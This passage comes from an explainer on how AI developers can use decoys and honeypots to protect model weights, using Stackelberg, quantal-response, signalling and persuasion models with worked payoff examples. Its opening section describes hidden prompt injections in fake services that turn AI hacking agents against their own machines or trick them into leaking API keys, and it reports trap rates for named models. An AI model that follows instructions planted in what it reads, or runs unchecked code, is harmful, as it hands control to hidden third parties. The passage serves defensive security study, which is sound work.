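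Some researchers have used decoys to attack the intruder's own computer. Pasquini and colleagues describe an active mode of Mantis, a system from late 2024, in which fake services contain hidden instructions for AI agents. An agent that follows them compromises the machine it is running on. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues achieved something similar without hidden instructions, by leaving a note that presented a command as useful to the agent. All three hacking tools they tested ran code without checking it.

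*AgentTrap* (2026) tried to trick agents into revealing the key to the attacker's own AI account by asking for it as if it were part of an exploit. This worked mainly on two hacking tools that could read the key from the environment they ran in. An attacker can prevent it by keeping the key where the agent can't reach it.

These counterattacks have a serious legal problem. In the United States and many other countries, accessing someone else's computer without permission is a crime, and the law makes no general exception for victims of an attack. Striking back could also damage a hospital or company that has done nothing wrong, because intruders often work through machines they have already broken into. An AI developer has little to gain from taking these risks when it could use the same decoy to raise an alarm and cut the intruder off.

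### Are stronger models harder to deceive?

Tracebit has drawn opposite conclusions about whether stronger models are easier to deceive. In July it wrote that the strongest agents were affected most, because Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the best attackers without the context bomb but never gained administrator access with it. In October it wrote that more capable models were harder to deceive.

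Both results can be true because the studies tested different things. A context bomb exploits a model's safety rules without needing to fool the model, and a capable commercial model may have strict rules. The October traps mostly depend on the agent misjudging what is real or worth pursuing, and a better model makes fewer such mistakes.

Decoys of the present kind will probably work less well on each new generation of models. In Horizon3.ai's white paper, newer models fell for fewer traps than older ones in the same family. Claude Opus 4.6 fell for 92 percent, Opus 4.7 for 77 percent and Opus 4.8 for 73 percent, while GPT-5.4 fell for 82 percent and GPT-5.5 for 72 percent. Horizon3.ai nevertheless argues that capability gives no protection, since models that recognised more traps didn't avoid more of them. *AgentTrap* found that its counterattack worked much more often on the smaller "Flash"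 models than on the "Pro" ones, some of which recognised the trick and refused to give up the key. Astra's 8 successes in 10 also support the prediction that decoys will become less effective.

Not all of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Roh and colleagues, for example, diverted AI attackers to a copy of a web application and compared attacks with and without this defence. But none of the trials took place in an AI laboratory, which limits what they show about protecting model weights. Tracebit deliberately misconfigured many settings in its July account, which gave the agents ten ways to succeed and good reason to explore. A thief who wants one known file may explore much less and touch far fewer decoys. The trials also did not test insiders, who may already know which files are real.

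## What does a defender gain by committing to a strategy?

A developer that plants decoys can often do better by telling potential attackers the odds that each target is a trap than by saying nothing, while keeping secret which targets are traps today. Police at Los Angeles International Airport have planned checkpoints in this way with a program called ARMOR, which Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) describe in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. Someone who watches the airport for months can learn how often each road has a checkpoint, but not where tomorrow's checkpoints will be.

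### Announcing the odds

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy first and the follower responds. Models of computer security often make the defender the leader because they assume that attackers will study a defence and react to it (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017, *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*).

Let *c*ₜ be the probability that a trap covers target *t*. An attacker who goes for *t* expects

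*a*(*t*) = *c*ₜ × (payoff if there is a trap) + (1 − *c*ₜ) × (payoff if there is none)

The defender's expected payoff when the attacker goes for *t*, written *d*(*t*), has the same form but uses the defender's payoffs. The attacker chooses a target with the highest *a*(*t*). The defender knows this and chooses the odds that make

max *d*(*t*), over the targets *t* with the highest *a*(*t*)

as large as possible. Game theorists call the solution a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. "Strong" refers to an assumption about ties: if several targets are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one the defender prefers. Attackers have no obvious reason to be so obliging, and this assumption turns out to matter a great deal.

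An attacker can respond well knowing only the odds the defender has chosen. The defender's job is harder because choosing those odds requires knowing what each target is worth to the attacker.

### Two stores and one trap

Suppose a developer keeps its newest model in store A and an older one in store B. The developer has one trap, a set of decoys and alarms that catches anyone who breaks into the store where the trap is set. It sets the trap at A with probability *x* and otherwise at B. The attacker can break into only one store. The payoffs are invented.

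| | A without the trap | B without the trap | Either store with the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 8 | 2 | −4 |
| Developer | −10 | −1 | 2 |

The expected payoffs are then

| | Attacker goes for A | Attacker goes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 8 − 12*x* | 6*x* − 4 |
| Developer | 12*x* − 10 | 2 − 3*x* |

First, suppose that the developer announces nothing and the attacker can't observe the odds. If the developer always trapped A, the attacker would go for B. The developer would then move the trap to B, and the attacker would switch to A. This cycle stops only when both sides choose at random, in a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The attacker is willing to randomise only if both stores are equally good, so

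8 − 12*x* = 6*x* − 4, which gives *x* = 2/3

The developer must also be indifferent between the two trap locations. If the attacker goes for A with probability *q*, the developer's expected payoff is 3*q* − 1 from a trap at A and 2 − 12*q* from a trap at B. These are equal when *q* = 1/5, which gives the developer an expected payoff of −0.4.

Now suppose the developer announces its odds and keeps to them. At *x* = 0.67, just above 2/3, the attacker expects −0.04 from A and 0.02 from B, so it chooses B. The developer's payoff is 2 − 3 × 0.67 = −0.01.

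The odds have hardly changed, but the developer does much better because commitment steers the attacker away from A. The attacker used to go for A one time in five, but now always goes for B, which the developer minds losing less. Always guarding A (*x* = 1) works less well. The attacker still goes for B every time but never meets a trap there, so the developer gets −1.

### Computing the best odds

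With more than two targets, a computer can find the best odds by a method that Conitzer and Sandholm published in 2006. For each target, the computer finds the odds that would be best for the defender if the attacker went for that target, considering only odds that make it at least as attractive to the attacker as every other target. Each of these calculations is a *linear program*, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The defender then uses the odds that gave the best result.

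For the two stores there are two programs.

- To bring the attacker to A, maximise 12*x* − 10 subject to 8 − 12*x* ≥ 6*x* − 4. The best *x* is 2/3, and the payoff is −2.
- To bring the attacker to B, maximise 2 − 3*x* subject to 6*x* − 4 ≥ 8 − 12*x*. The best *x* is again 2/3, and the payoff is 0.

The second program gives the defender a higher payoff, so the strong Stackelberg equilibrium has *x* = 2/3 and a payoff of 0. Both programs have their optimum where the attacker is indifferent between A and B. This is typical, because the defender wants to make B as safe as possible without driving the attacker to A, and can do so only until both give the attacker the same payoff.

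In *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, Conitzer and Korzhyk show that all these programs can be merged into one. It becomes much harder to compute a solution when the defender faces several types of attacker at once.

### When commitment helps

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy in a two-player game can do at least as well as in a Nash equilibrium of the same game. This is mainly because the leader can always commit to its Nash equilibrium strategy, and may be able to find a better one. The result holds even without assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, if the leader can adjust its odds slightly to get the response it wants.

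The proof has conditions that a developer might not meet. It covers two players, and most of von Stengel and Zamir's conclusions fail with three or more, so a developer that faces several competing thieves can't rely on it. The leader must also be able to commit fully. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can only promise to choose from a set of actions. If the actions lie on a line and the leader can commit to one of several separate ranges, its payoff stays between what it would get by moving simultaneously and what it would get by committing fully. With other kinds of partial commitment, the leader can do worse than it would by moving simultaneously.

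A defender gains nothing by committing in a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the developer's payoffs in the example were −8, −2 and 4, the exact opposites of the attacker's, both sides would get 0 at *x* = 2/3 whichever store the attacker picked. The developer would also get 0 in the Nash equilibrium. Steering the attacker can't help in such a game, because the attacker always prefers the target that is worst for the defender.

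The gain from commitment therefore depends on the attacker and the developer having different priorities. In the original example, A is worth four times as much as B to the attacker, but for the developer, losing A is ten times as bad as losing B. Real checkpoints could easily differ in a similar way. A criminal who wants to sell cheap access to a model may be nearly as happy with last year's version, while the developer may worry most about a new model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

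### If the attacker can't see the odds

A developer may not know whether attackers have learned its odds, but Korzhyk and colleagues proved that this often doesn't matter. In a large class of security games, any strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use the same odds whether or not attackers know them. The two-store game belongs to this class, and *x* = 2/3 is the answer with or without an announcement.

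The class requires that any trap or guard that can cover a group of targets together can also cover any part of that group. A trap that covers one store at a time meets this condition automatically. Air marshals often don't, because they have to fly out and back and can't skip a flight in the middle.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. One guard can watch either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The payoffs are as follows.

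| Target | Defender, if guarded / unguarded | Attacker, if guarded / unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The defender strongly prefers that the attacker choose target 1. If the guard always watches the first pair, the attacker prefers target 2. If the guard watches it only half the time, the attacker finds targets 1 and 2 equally attractive. The defender's best commitment is therefore to spend the other half guarding targets the attacker doesn't want, which gets the defender 9.5 if the attacker breaks the tie in its favour. If the attacker can't observe how the guard's time is split, the defender gains nothing by leaving the first pair. The Nash strategy is then to guard that pair all the time, so the attacker chooses target 2 and the defender gets −2.

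A developer could face the same problem if its alarm covered a whole storage server and could not exclude individual folders. In random tests, though, Korzhyk and colleagues found that such constraints almost never made the Stackelberg strategy the wrong choice against an attacker who can't see it.

The guarantee no longer holds when an attacker hits several targets at once, and the two strategies differed in a relatively large share of the test games with such attackers. This limitation matters for AI intruders, because the one at Hugging Face took thousands of actions and would not have had to choose between store A and store B.

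### What happens in a tie?

At exactly *x* = 2/3, the attacker expects 0 from either store. The developer gets 0 if the attacker picks B, −2 if the attacker picks A, and −1 if the attacker splits evenly between them. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes the attacker picks B. If the attacker splits evenly instead, the developer does worse than the −0.4 it gets in the Nash equilibrium.

The usual justification for this assumption is that the defender can break the tie by shifting the odds slightly, as the move from 2/3 to 0.67 does. Assuming that ties go against the defender would be more cautious, but then no choice of odds is best. The developer would get −2 at 2/3, −0.01 at 0.67 and −0.001 at 0.667, and could always do slightly better by moving closer to 2/3 without reaching it.

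A small shift isn't always enough. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) give a counterexample in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*. One guard can cover either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The attacker gains 1, 2, 3 and 4 from attacking targets 1 to 4, respectively, when they are unguarded, and loses 1, 2, 3 and 8 when they are guarded. Catching the attacker at target 2 is worth 100 to the defender, far more than at any other target.

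The strong Stackelberg solution covers the group half the time. Targets 1, 2 and 3 then all give the attacker 0, and the solution assumes that the attacker chooses target 2, which would give the defender 50. But the defender can't induce that choice, because the attacker prefers target 3 if coverage is slightly lower and target 1 if it is slightly higher. Either way, the defender gets about 0. The best result the defender can bring about is roughly 8.8, by covering the group just over 9/14 of the time so that the attacker chooses target 4.

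Guo and colleagues simulated games in ten settings, with each guard covering a group of 24 to 42 targets at once. The standard solution overstated what the defender could guarantee in 18 to 38 percent of games, and in 4 to 14 percent a different strategy would have guaranteed more. They also proved that the problem disappears if a guard can cover any part of its group and the target the defender wants attacked has at least some coverage. Defenders can place most decoys wherever they like, so this objection is less serious for decoys than for patrols.

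### Attackers who make mistakes

A more recent objection applies even when the defender can put any trap anywhere. The shift from 2/3 to 0.67 works only because the attacker notices a difference of 0.06 between the two stores and always acts on it. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Best Response* that this is an odd assumption for a theory of deception, since deception is meant to make attackers uncertain and mistaken.

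They use a *quantal response* model instead, in which the attacker usually picks better targets but sometimes errs. In its common form, called logit, the probability of choosing target *t* is

e^(λ*a*(*t*)) / (the sum of e^(λ*a*(*k*)) over all targets *k*)

The parameter λ measures how sharply the attacker distinguishes between targets. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses at random, and as λ grows the attacker gets closer to always choosing the best target. Tied targets are equally likely to be chosen at every λ. Nearly tied targets are almost equally likely to be chosen, and the gap needed to steer the attacker is roughly proportional to 1/λ.

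Take the two stores and an attacker with λ = 1. At *x* = 0.67 this attacker still goes for A 48.5 percent of the time, and the developer gets −0.96. The best choice is to trap A more often, with *x* at about 0.77. The attacker then goes for A only 13 percent of the time, and the developer gets

0.13 × (−0.76) + 0.87 × (−0.31) ≈ −0.37

The table compares several choices of *x*. A perfect attacker is one who always picks the better store.

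| Chance of a trap at A | Perfect attacker | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | Random attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.70 | −0.96 | −0.99 |
| 0.69 | −0.07 | −0.09 | −0.72 | −0.90 |
| 0.77 | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.37 | −0.54 |
| 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |

At 0.67 the developer does best against a perfect attacker but loses heavily to all the others. Moving to 0.77 lowers the developer's payoff by 0.30 if the attacker is perfect and raises it by 0.59 if λ is 1. At 0.80 the developer gets −0.4 whatever the attacker does, which happens to equal the Nash payoff. In this example, then, commitment can raise the payoff from −0.4 to at most 0, and the developer has to decide how much of that gain to risk on the attacker being precise.

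The extra margin also protects a developer who has misjudged the attacker. If the new model is worth 9 to the attacker instead of 8, an attacker facing *x* = 0.67 expects 0.29 from A and chooses it, leaving the developer with an expected loss of 1.96. At *x* = 0.77, the attacker still prefers B. The same problem can arise when attackers have to estimate *x*, since few could tell 0.67 from 0.65. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) shows that the commitment that is optimal against a fully informed follower (here, the attacker) can be far from optimal when the follower sees only a limited number of draws.

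### How large is the benefit?

Rahman and colleagues tested their remedy on simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines with real software vulnerabilities. The defender announces the odds that each machine has a honeypot, and the attacker picks one machine. In the 16-machine network, some machines are copies of others, as in most real networks.

In the main version of the larger network, the strong Stackelberg solution left the attacker indifferent between five machines, three servers and two gateways. It promised the defender a payoff of −76.92. Against logit attackers it delivered between −77.41 and −77.45, because they split their attacks among all five and the defender minded losing some of these machines more than others. In general, against a nearly perfect logit attacker the overstatement is

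(the defender's best payoff among the tied targets) − (the average of its payoffs among them)

The loss comes from assets that the attacker values equally but the defender doesn't. If a developer has three copies of the same checkpoint in equally important places, it doesn't care which one a thief picks, so identical copies do no harm by themselves.

The quantal strategy beat the standard one in all 144 combinations of network, scoring system, assumed λ and true λ, so the defender benefited even when it guessed λ wrong. In the main version, the two strategies protected almost the same machines and differed mainly in the exact odds. Putting every honeypot on the most valuable machine did worse than placing honeypots at random.

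The headline result is a gain of 46 to 175 percent across 25 parameter settings. The gains in the main version were only 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1 percent, and Rahman and colleagues call them modest. They recalculated and rescaled the payoffs for each of the 25 settings, so the percentages can't be compared directly with the main results.

Percentage gains in payoff mean little because the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. Against the attacker with λ = 1, moving from *x* = 2/3 to 0.77 raises the developer's payoff from −1 to −0.37, a gain of 63 percent. Subtracting 100 from all the developer's payoffs would not change anyone's decisions, but it would reduce the same gain to 0.6 percent.

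The gap between the defender's predicted and achieved payoffs is more informative, and it varied widely. When Rahman and colleagues scored the same vulnerabilities by an older standard, nine machines tied, and the defender's payoff ranged from −63.1 to −91.7 across them. The standard solution predicted a payoff of about −63 but achieved about −80. Against an attacker with λ = 2, the quantal strategy achieved about −65.5. A defender can therefore check in advance whether ties are a serious problem by comparing its own losses across the tied targets.

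Rahman and colleagues tested the quantal strategy against 18 kinds of attacker, some of which did not follow the logit model. It won against 12, effectively tied with two and lost narrowly to four, all of which usually or always chose the single best target. Frontier AI agents may come to resemble these four in comparing expected payoffs, which would make the quantal strategy less useful. Nobody has measured λ for an AI intruder. Rahman and colleagues took their values of λ from studies of people in physical security games, and their model involves a single attack with no learning.

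In this model, an attacker who makes some mistakes can also be more dangerous than a flawless one. On the smaller network, the defender's best possible payoff was −48.94 against a perfect attacker and −51.19 against one with λ = 0.5. Similarly, in the example with two stores, the developer can get almost 0 against a perfect attacker, who is easy to steer, but only about −0.40 against one with λ = 0.5. The developer does best against a completely random attacker, with an expected payoff of 0.5 from leaving the trap at A.

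### Why would an attacker believe the announcement?

Suppose the developer announces *x* = 0.67, and the attacker believes it and chooses B. The developer could then raise its payoff from −0.01 to 2 by moving the trap to B. An attacker who expects this won't believe the announcement, and the two sides return to the Nash equilibrium. A Stackelberg leader must therefore be unable to go back on its commitment, as Conitzer stresses in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017).

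Reputation is one way to make a commitment believable, because a developer that has kept to its odds for years has something to lose by cheating. However, *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that a leader can build a reputation only for behaviour that the follower can distinguish. An attacker outside a company's network cannot tell a trap at A from a trap at B. If all the leader's actions look the same to the follower, commitment adds nothing and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

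An AI laboratory would therefore need someone to check its draws. It could do so in four steps.

1. A program chooses the location of the traps at random each week, and no single employee can override it.
2. Before the week begins, the laboratory publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the locations. The fingerprint reveals nothing but would no longer match if anyone altered the list. (The list must include a long random number, or an attacker could compute the fingerprints of all the likely lists and see which one matches.)
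3. After the week, an outside auditor receives the list and checks it against the fingerprint and the laboratory's logs.
4. Once a year, the auditor reports whether the locations fit the published odds.

With *x* = 0.77, the trap should be at A in about 40 weeks out of 52. The chance of 30 weeks or fewer is below 1 percent, so a laboratory that secretly tossed a fair coin instead would probably be caught within a year. A laboratory that used 0.72 probably wouldn't be caught, but small deviations hardly matter, because a perfect attacker prefers B whenever *x* is above 2/3. The old lists should go only to the auditor, since publishing them would teach attackers what the laboratory's decoys look like. The laboratory must also be unable to repeat the draw until it likes the result, which it could ensure by combining its own secret number, fixed in advance, with a public random number that appears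 later.

A simpler promise might be enough. Suppose the laboratory commits only to trapping A *at least* 70 percent of the time. The attacker will go for B at any *x* in that range, so the laboratory will want to trap A as seldom as its promise allows. It will therefore set *x* to 0.7, for a payoff of −0.1. This promise gives the laboratory most of the benefit of commitment, and a company could put it in a security policy without revealing its exact odds.

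None of this works on an insider who can see where the traps are, or on attackers who never hear of the announcement. In the two-store game, though, the developer loses little by making the announcement.

### Commitment or secrecy?

Security services keep many secrets, even though in simple models a defender does at least as well by truthfully disclosing its defences. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, note that this holds when the attacker knows everything about the defender except its choice of defence. It also assumes that telling the truth costs no more than hiding it.

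The answer can change when the defender has private information, for example about its costs or how well its defences work. Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, found that secrecy or deception could then be strictly better than disclosing the truth, even in a single encounter. Their later model with Alagoz finds the same over several periods, because some defenders gain by looking like defenders that interest attackers less. But if the attacker learns the true defence after each period, a defender can't profit from a lie for more than one period, because the attacker compares what the defender said with what it did and learns what kind of defender it is.

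In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An et al. (2017) compare commitment with secrecy about the number of guards. In their example, a police station protects districts A, B and C, and is equally likely to have one patrol or two. An attacker gains 12 from an unguarded A or B and 2 from an unguarded C. The police lose whatever the attacker gains, and a failed attack is worth 0 to both sides.

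If the police reveal that they have two patrols, their best odds of guarding the three districts are 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4. Every district then gives the attacker 1.5, so the police get −1.5. Now suppose that they put the second patrol in plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol and can't tell whether there is another. With one patrol, the police guard A or B with probability 1/2 each, and with two they guard both. The attacker's average gain from A or B is

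½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3

which is more than the 2 available at C. The attacker therefore goes for A or B, and on days with two patrols is certain to fail. The police get 0 on those days instead of −1.5. Secrecy helps here even though the attacker knows that the police may be hiding a patrol and reasons about it correctly.

The result reverses if the police value an arrest in C at 8 instead of 0. The game is then no longer zero-sum. If the police announce the same odds and the attacker breaks the tie by going for C, the police expect ¼ × 8 + ¾ × (−2) = 0.5, which is more than the 0 they get from secrecy.

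Guo and colleagues then varied how strongly the two sides' interests conflicted in random games. They built the defender's payoffs by mixing exact opposites of the attacker's payoffs with random numbers. Secrecy was better on average when the opposites made up more than about 93 percent of the mixture, and commitment was better below that. Guo and colleagues think many security problems are close enough to zero-sum for secrecy to be better, which would explain the use of plain-clothes police. However, the threshold is high and comes from simulated games with 20 targets.

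How much an AI developer gains by announcing its strategy probably depends on the attacker. A rival state may want precisely the model that the developer most wants to protect, and for the same reasons. That conflict is close to zero-sum, which favours keeping the number of decoys secret. A criminal group that wants any model it can sell has different priorities from the developer's, so the developer has more to gain by announcing odds of hitting a decoy that steer the group towards a less dangerous model.

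Secrecy is also safer when the developer doesn't know what attackers want. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015) found that a government that discloses its defences can waste money on high-value targets if it underestimates how much the attacker values them, and can leave low-value targets undefended if it makes the opposite mistake. If it keeps its defences secret, its best plan is to defend every target to some degree, so these mistakes matter less.

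The police example leaves out deterrence, because the attacker always attacks somewhere. A burglar or hacker may prefer to stay away if the odds are bad enough. In the earlier game with three servers, an intruder who knows that two of them are fakes leaves, and the developer loses nothing. Suppose that the developer hides the second fake and the intruder thinks each server has an even chance of being real. The intruder then copies the files, and the developer's expected payoff is

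⅓ × (−10) + ⅔ × 3 ≈ −1.33

Here the developer should reveal how strong its defence is. Hiding the second fake makes the developer more likely to catch an intruder, but on average the catches don't make up for the thefts.

A developer can combine the two approaches by applying them to different facts. It could promise that traps cover its most dangerous model at least a stated share of the time, have an auditor confirm this, and say nothing about how many other decoys it has. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned traps without giving odds, so a potential thief had reason to worry but no basis for preferring one target to another.

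## What should decoys look like if attackers can test them?

An intruder who finds a cloud key in an old backup has to guess whether it is real. The defender can influence this guess by choosing how the key looks and how many fakes to place around it, but the intruder may be able to check the key before using it.

### Disguises in both directions

In a *signalling game*, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other updates their beliefs and then acts. Here the defender knows each system's type (real or decoy), and the message is how the defender makes it look. Carroll and Grosu modelled honeypots this way in 2011. As Pawlick and colleagues describe the model, the defender can make a honeypot look like a normal server, or a normal server look like a honeypot so that attackers leave it alone. (Tracebit's fake report did the same by labelling real targets as canaries.)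 Disguising a system doesn't reduce the defender's payoff in this model, but it does in a later one by Çeker and colleagues.

The solution is a *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, a Nash equilibrium in which the attacker's beliefs also follow from the defender's strategy by Bayes' rule. The attacker can tell real systems from decoys by their appearance in a *separating* equilibrium, but not in a *pooling* equilibrium, where they all look the same.

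Carroll and Grosu's honeypot game has no separating equilibrium, in which a server's appearance would reveal whether it is real. If real servers looked real and honeypots looked like honeypots, attackers would target only the servers that looked real, and the defender would gain by swapping the disguises. The game does have pooling equilibria, in which both types look the same, and hybrid equilibria, in which the defender randomises and attackers learn a little from a server's appearance.

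Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, adapted this game and gave it the following payoffs.

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal system | Attacker 15, defender −10 | Attacker 0, defender 1 |
| Honeypot | Attacker −22, defender 5 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

When everything looks the same, the attacker can go only by the share of honeypots, *h*. Attacking pays if

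15(1 − *h*) − 22*h* > 0

which means that *h* is below about 40.5 percent. With 40 percent honeypots, the attacker therefore attacks every system, and the defender gets 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4. With 41 percent, the attacker withdraws from all of them and the defender gets 0.59. One percentage point of honeypots is worth more than four points to the defender, while the attacker's own payoff falls only from 0.2 to 0.

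In this model each extra honeypot takes the place of a useful system, so the defender would like to stay just above this threshold. That is risky because, as Pawlick and Zhu warn, a malicious attacker may accept a small loss to cause a large one. At 41 percent honeypots, attacking anyway would lower the attacker's payoff by only 0.17 but the defender's by 4.4. Raising the share to 50 percent would increase the attacker's loss to 3.5, and the defender would give up only 0.09 to do it.

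### Decoys that leak evidence

Attackers can detect some deployed honeypots by testing them. Many honeypots run on virtual machines, for example, and some instructions take longer on a virtual machine than on a physical one. An attacker can time a loop of these instructions and treat any system that takes longer than some limit as a likely honeypot. A lower limit catches more honeypots but also mistakes more real systems for honeypots.

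Pawlick and Zhu added such a detector to their game. After the defender chooses what a system looks like, the attacker may see evidence that the appearance is false. In their main example, both sides know that this evidence appears for 80 percent of disguised systems and, wrongly, for 50 percent of undisguised ones.

Suppose that half of the systems are honeypots and all of them look normal. Without a detector, the attacker withdraws. With one, a system that shows no evidence of deception is real with probability

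(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.71

The attacker needs only 0.595 to attack, so a 50 percent share of honeypots no longer keeps attackers away, and the defender's payoff drops from 0.5 to about −2. The defender would need about 52 percent honeypots to deter this attacker completely.

But the same detector helps a defender who has too few honeypots. Pawlick and Zhu found this when honeypots made up roughly 30 to 40 percent of the network. In this range, neither side does best with a fixed strategy, so the defender randomises its disguises and the attacker randomises some of its responses. Solving their game with 35 percent honeypots gives these results.

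| Attacker's detector | Real systems attacked | Honeypots attacked | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | −4.75 |
| Catches 80% of disguises, 50% false alarms | 62% | 38% | −3.08 |
| Catches 90%, 30% false alarms | 75% | 25% | −4.28 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | −6.50 |

Without a detector, the attacker attacks every system. A poor detector makes the attacker cautious, and 38 percent of the real systems escape attack, which more than makes up for the honeypots that catch nobody. As the detector improves, the attacker mistakes fewer real systems for honeypots and the benefit shrinks, until a perfect detector leaves the defender worse off than if the attacker had no detector.

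### The best bait is also the most worth checking

Pawlick and Zhu's attacker gets the evidence without any effort. In practice, checking takes time and work, so an attacker has to decide whether it is worthwhile. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) studies this decision for honeytokens such as fake passwords and access keys. Intruders have good reason to try stray keys, since many of them work. Gans cites a 2023 search of public code repositories that found 1,681 working credentials, which gave access to accounts at 723 organisations. Intruders also have reason to be careful, because fingerprinting had exposed 7,605 decoy systems on the internet by 2018.

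Gans treats the problem as one of *Bayesian persuasion*, a model that Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in 2011. A sender who can observe the facts commits in advance to a rule for disclosing them to a receiver, who then acts. In a signalling game, by contrast, the defender can change any disguise at will. In the most commonly studied version of Bayesian persuasion, the sender is the receiver's only source of information (*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers*, 2026), but Gans's intruder also has a private test.

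To see why this matters, suppose that a real key is worth 10 to an intruder and that using a decoy costs the intruder 5. (These payoffs are invented.) If a share *d* of the keys are decoys, using one without checking gives the intruder on average

10(1 − *d*) − 5*d* = 10 − 15*d*

This is zero or more as long as *d* is at most 2/3. A developer that wants to catch intruders would therefore make two out of every three keys decoys, because a higher share would lead the intruder to leave all the keys alone and a lower share would catch fewer intruders.

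If the intruder has a perfect test that doesn't trigger an alert, they can check each key and use only the real ones, for an average of 10(1 − *d*) minus the price of the test. At *d* = 2/3, this is 3.33 before subtracting that price. Without the test the intruder would get 0, so the test is worth 3.33. The table shows the value of this test at other values of *d*, along with the value of a poorer test that real keys pass 90 percent of the time and decoys pass 30 percent of the time.

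| Share of decoys | Value of a perfect test | Value of the poorer test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| 66.7% | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0 |

Both tests are most useful to the intruder when 2/3 of the keys are decoys, which is the share the developer would have chosen and the point where the intruder is undecided about using a key. Below that share, the intruder would use the key anyway, so a test helps only by exposing a decoy, which becomes more likely as decoys become more common. Above it, the intruder would otherwise leave, so a test helps only by finding a real key, which becomes less likely as decoys become more common.

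Gans shows that this holds for any informative private test, regardless of its accuracy or number of outcomes. It also holds when the intruder can choose among several tests with fixed prices, as long as at least one is worth buying.

If the perfect test costs 2, the intruder will buy it whenever it is worth more than 2. When the share of decoys, *d*, is below 2/3, the test is worth 5*d*, which is at most 2 only if *d* is at most 0.4. The developer can therefore keep the intruder from testing by cutting the share from 67 to 40 percent. Raising it above 80 percent would also stop the intruder from buying the test, but the intruder would then leave without using anything.

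### High, intermediate and low checking costs

The developer's best choice depends on how much an intruder gives up to run the test and on how many decoys the developer has. Suppose a developer has 6 real keys and 60 decoys. It can sort the real keys and decoys into groups that look different, such as by putting some in a current configuration file and others in a folder that is obviously bait. Intruders know the share of decoys in each group. Over a year, a different intruder finds each key. The developer gains 8 for each decoy an intruder uses, because using it exposes the intruder, and loses 4 for each real key an intruder uses.

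| Price of a perfect test | Developer's best arrangement | Real keys used | Decoys used | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (high) | 12 decoys among the real keys, 48 in an obvious pile | 6 | 12 | 72 |
| 2 (intermediate) | 4 decoys among the real keys, 56 in an obvious pile | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 (low) | All 60 decoys among the real keys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a price of 4 the test costs more than it could ever be worth, so the developer can ignore it. This is Gans's first result, that expensive verification leaves the usual persuasion outcome unchanged. (At exactly 2/3 the intruder gains nothing by using a key. Removing one decoy would make the intruder strictly prefer to use it.)

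At a price of 2, the developer can keep only 4 decoys with the 6 real keys. This makes the test not worth buying, so nobody buys it, but its availability still helps intruders. Those who find a key in the mixed group now gain 4 on average instead of 0, and the developer's payoff falls from 72 to 8. A security team that looked for signs of testing would find none and might conclude that testing was not a problem.

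If testing a key lowers the intruder's payoff by 1, the bait can be at most 20 percent decoys. Six real keys could then hide only one decoy, and the developer would gain 8 from it but lose 24 from the real keys. The developer does better to put all 60 decoys among the real keys. The chance of finding a real key is then 1 in 11, which is worth 0.91 on average to an intruder who tests. That is less than the 1 lost by testing, so the intruder leaves. With these payoffs, the developer should switch from bait to deterrence once a test lowers the intruder's payoff by less than about 1.67.

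Deterring intruders takes many decoys. Suppose the developer has only 12. If it mixes them all with the 6 real keys, intruders pay 1 to test each key and use all the real ones, so the developer loses 24. It does better to hide one real key among 10 decoys, a group intruders will ignore, and put one decoy with the other five real keys. The last decoy goes unused. Intruders then use the five real keys and the one decoy with them, and the developer loses 12. This illustrates Gans's point that at low costs the defender may concentrate decoys where they discourage attacks, and that the outcome depends on how many decoys already exist.

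What decoys should look like also depends on how hard it is to rearrange the real and fake keys. A defender can put a fake key anywhere, but a real one has to be where the software that uses it is configured to look.

These arrangements have the same credibility problem as announced odds. Once intruders trust that only 40 percent of a group are decoys, the developer can gain 8 for each extra decoy it secretly adds, so an auditor would have to check the share of decoys in each group.

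### Fewer alerts, but as many thefts

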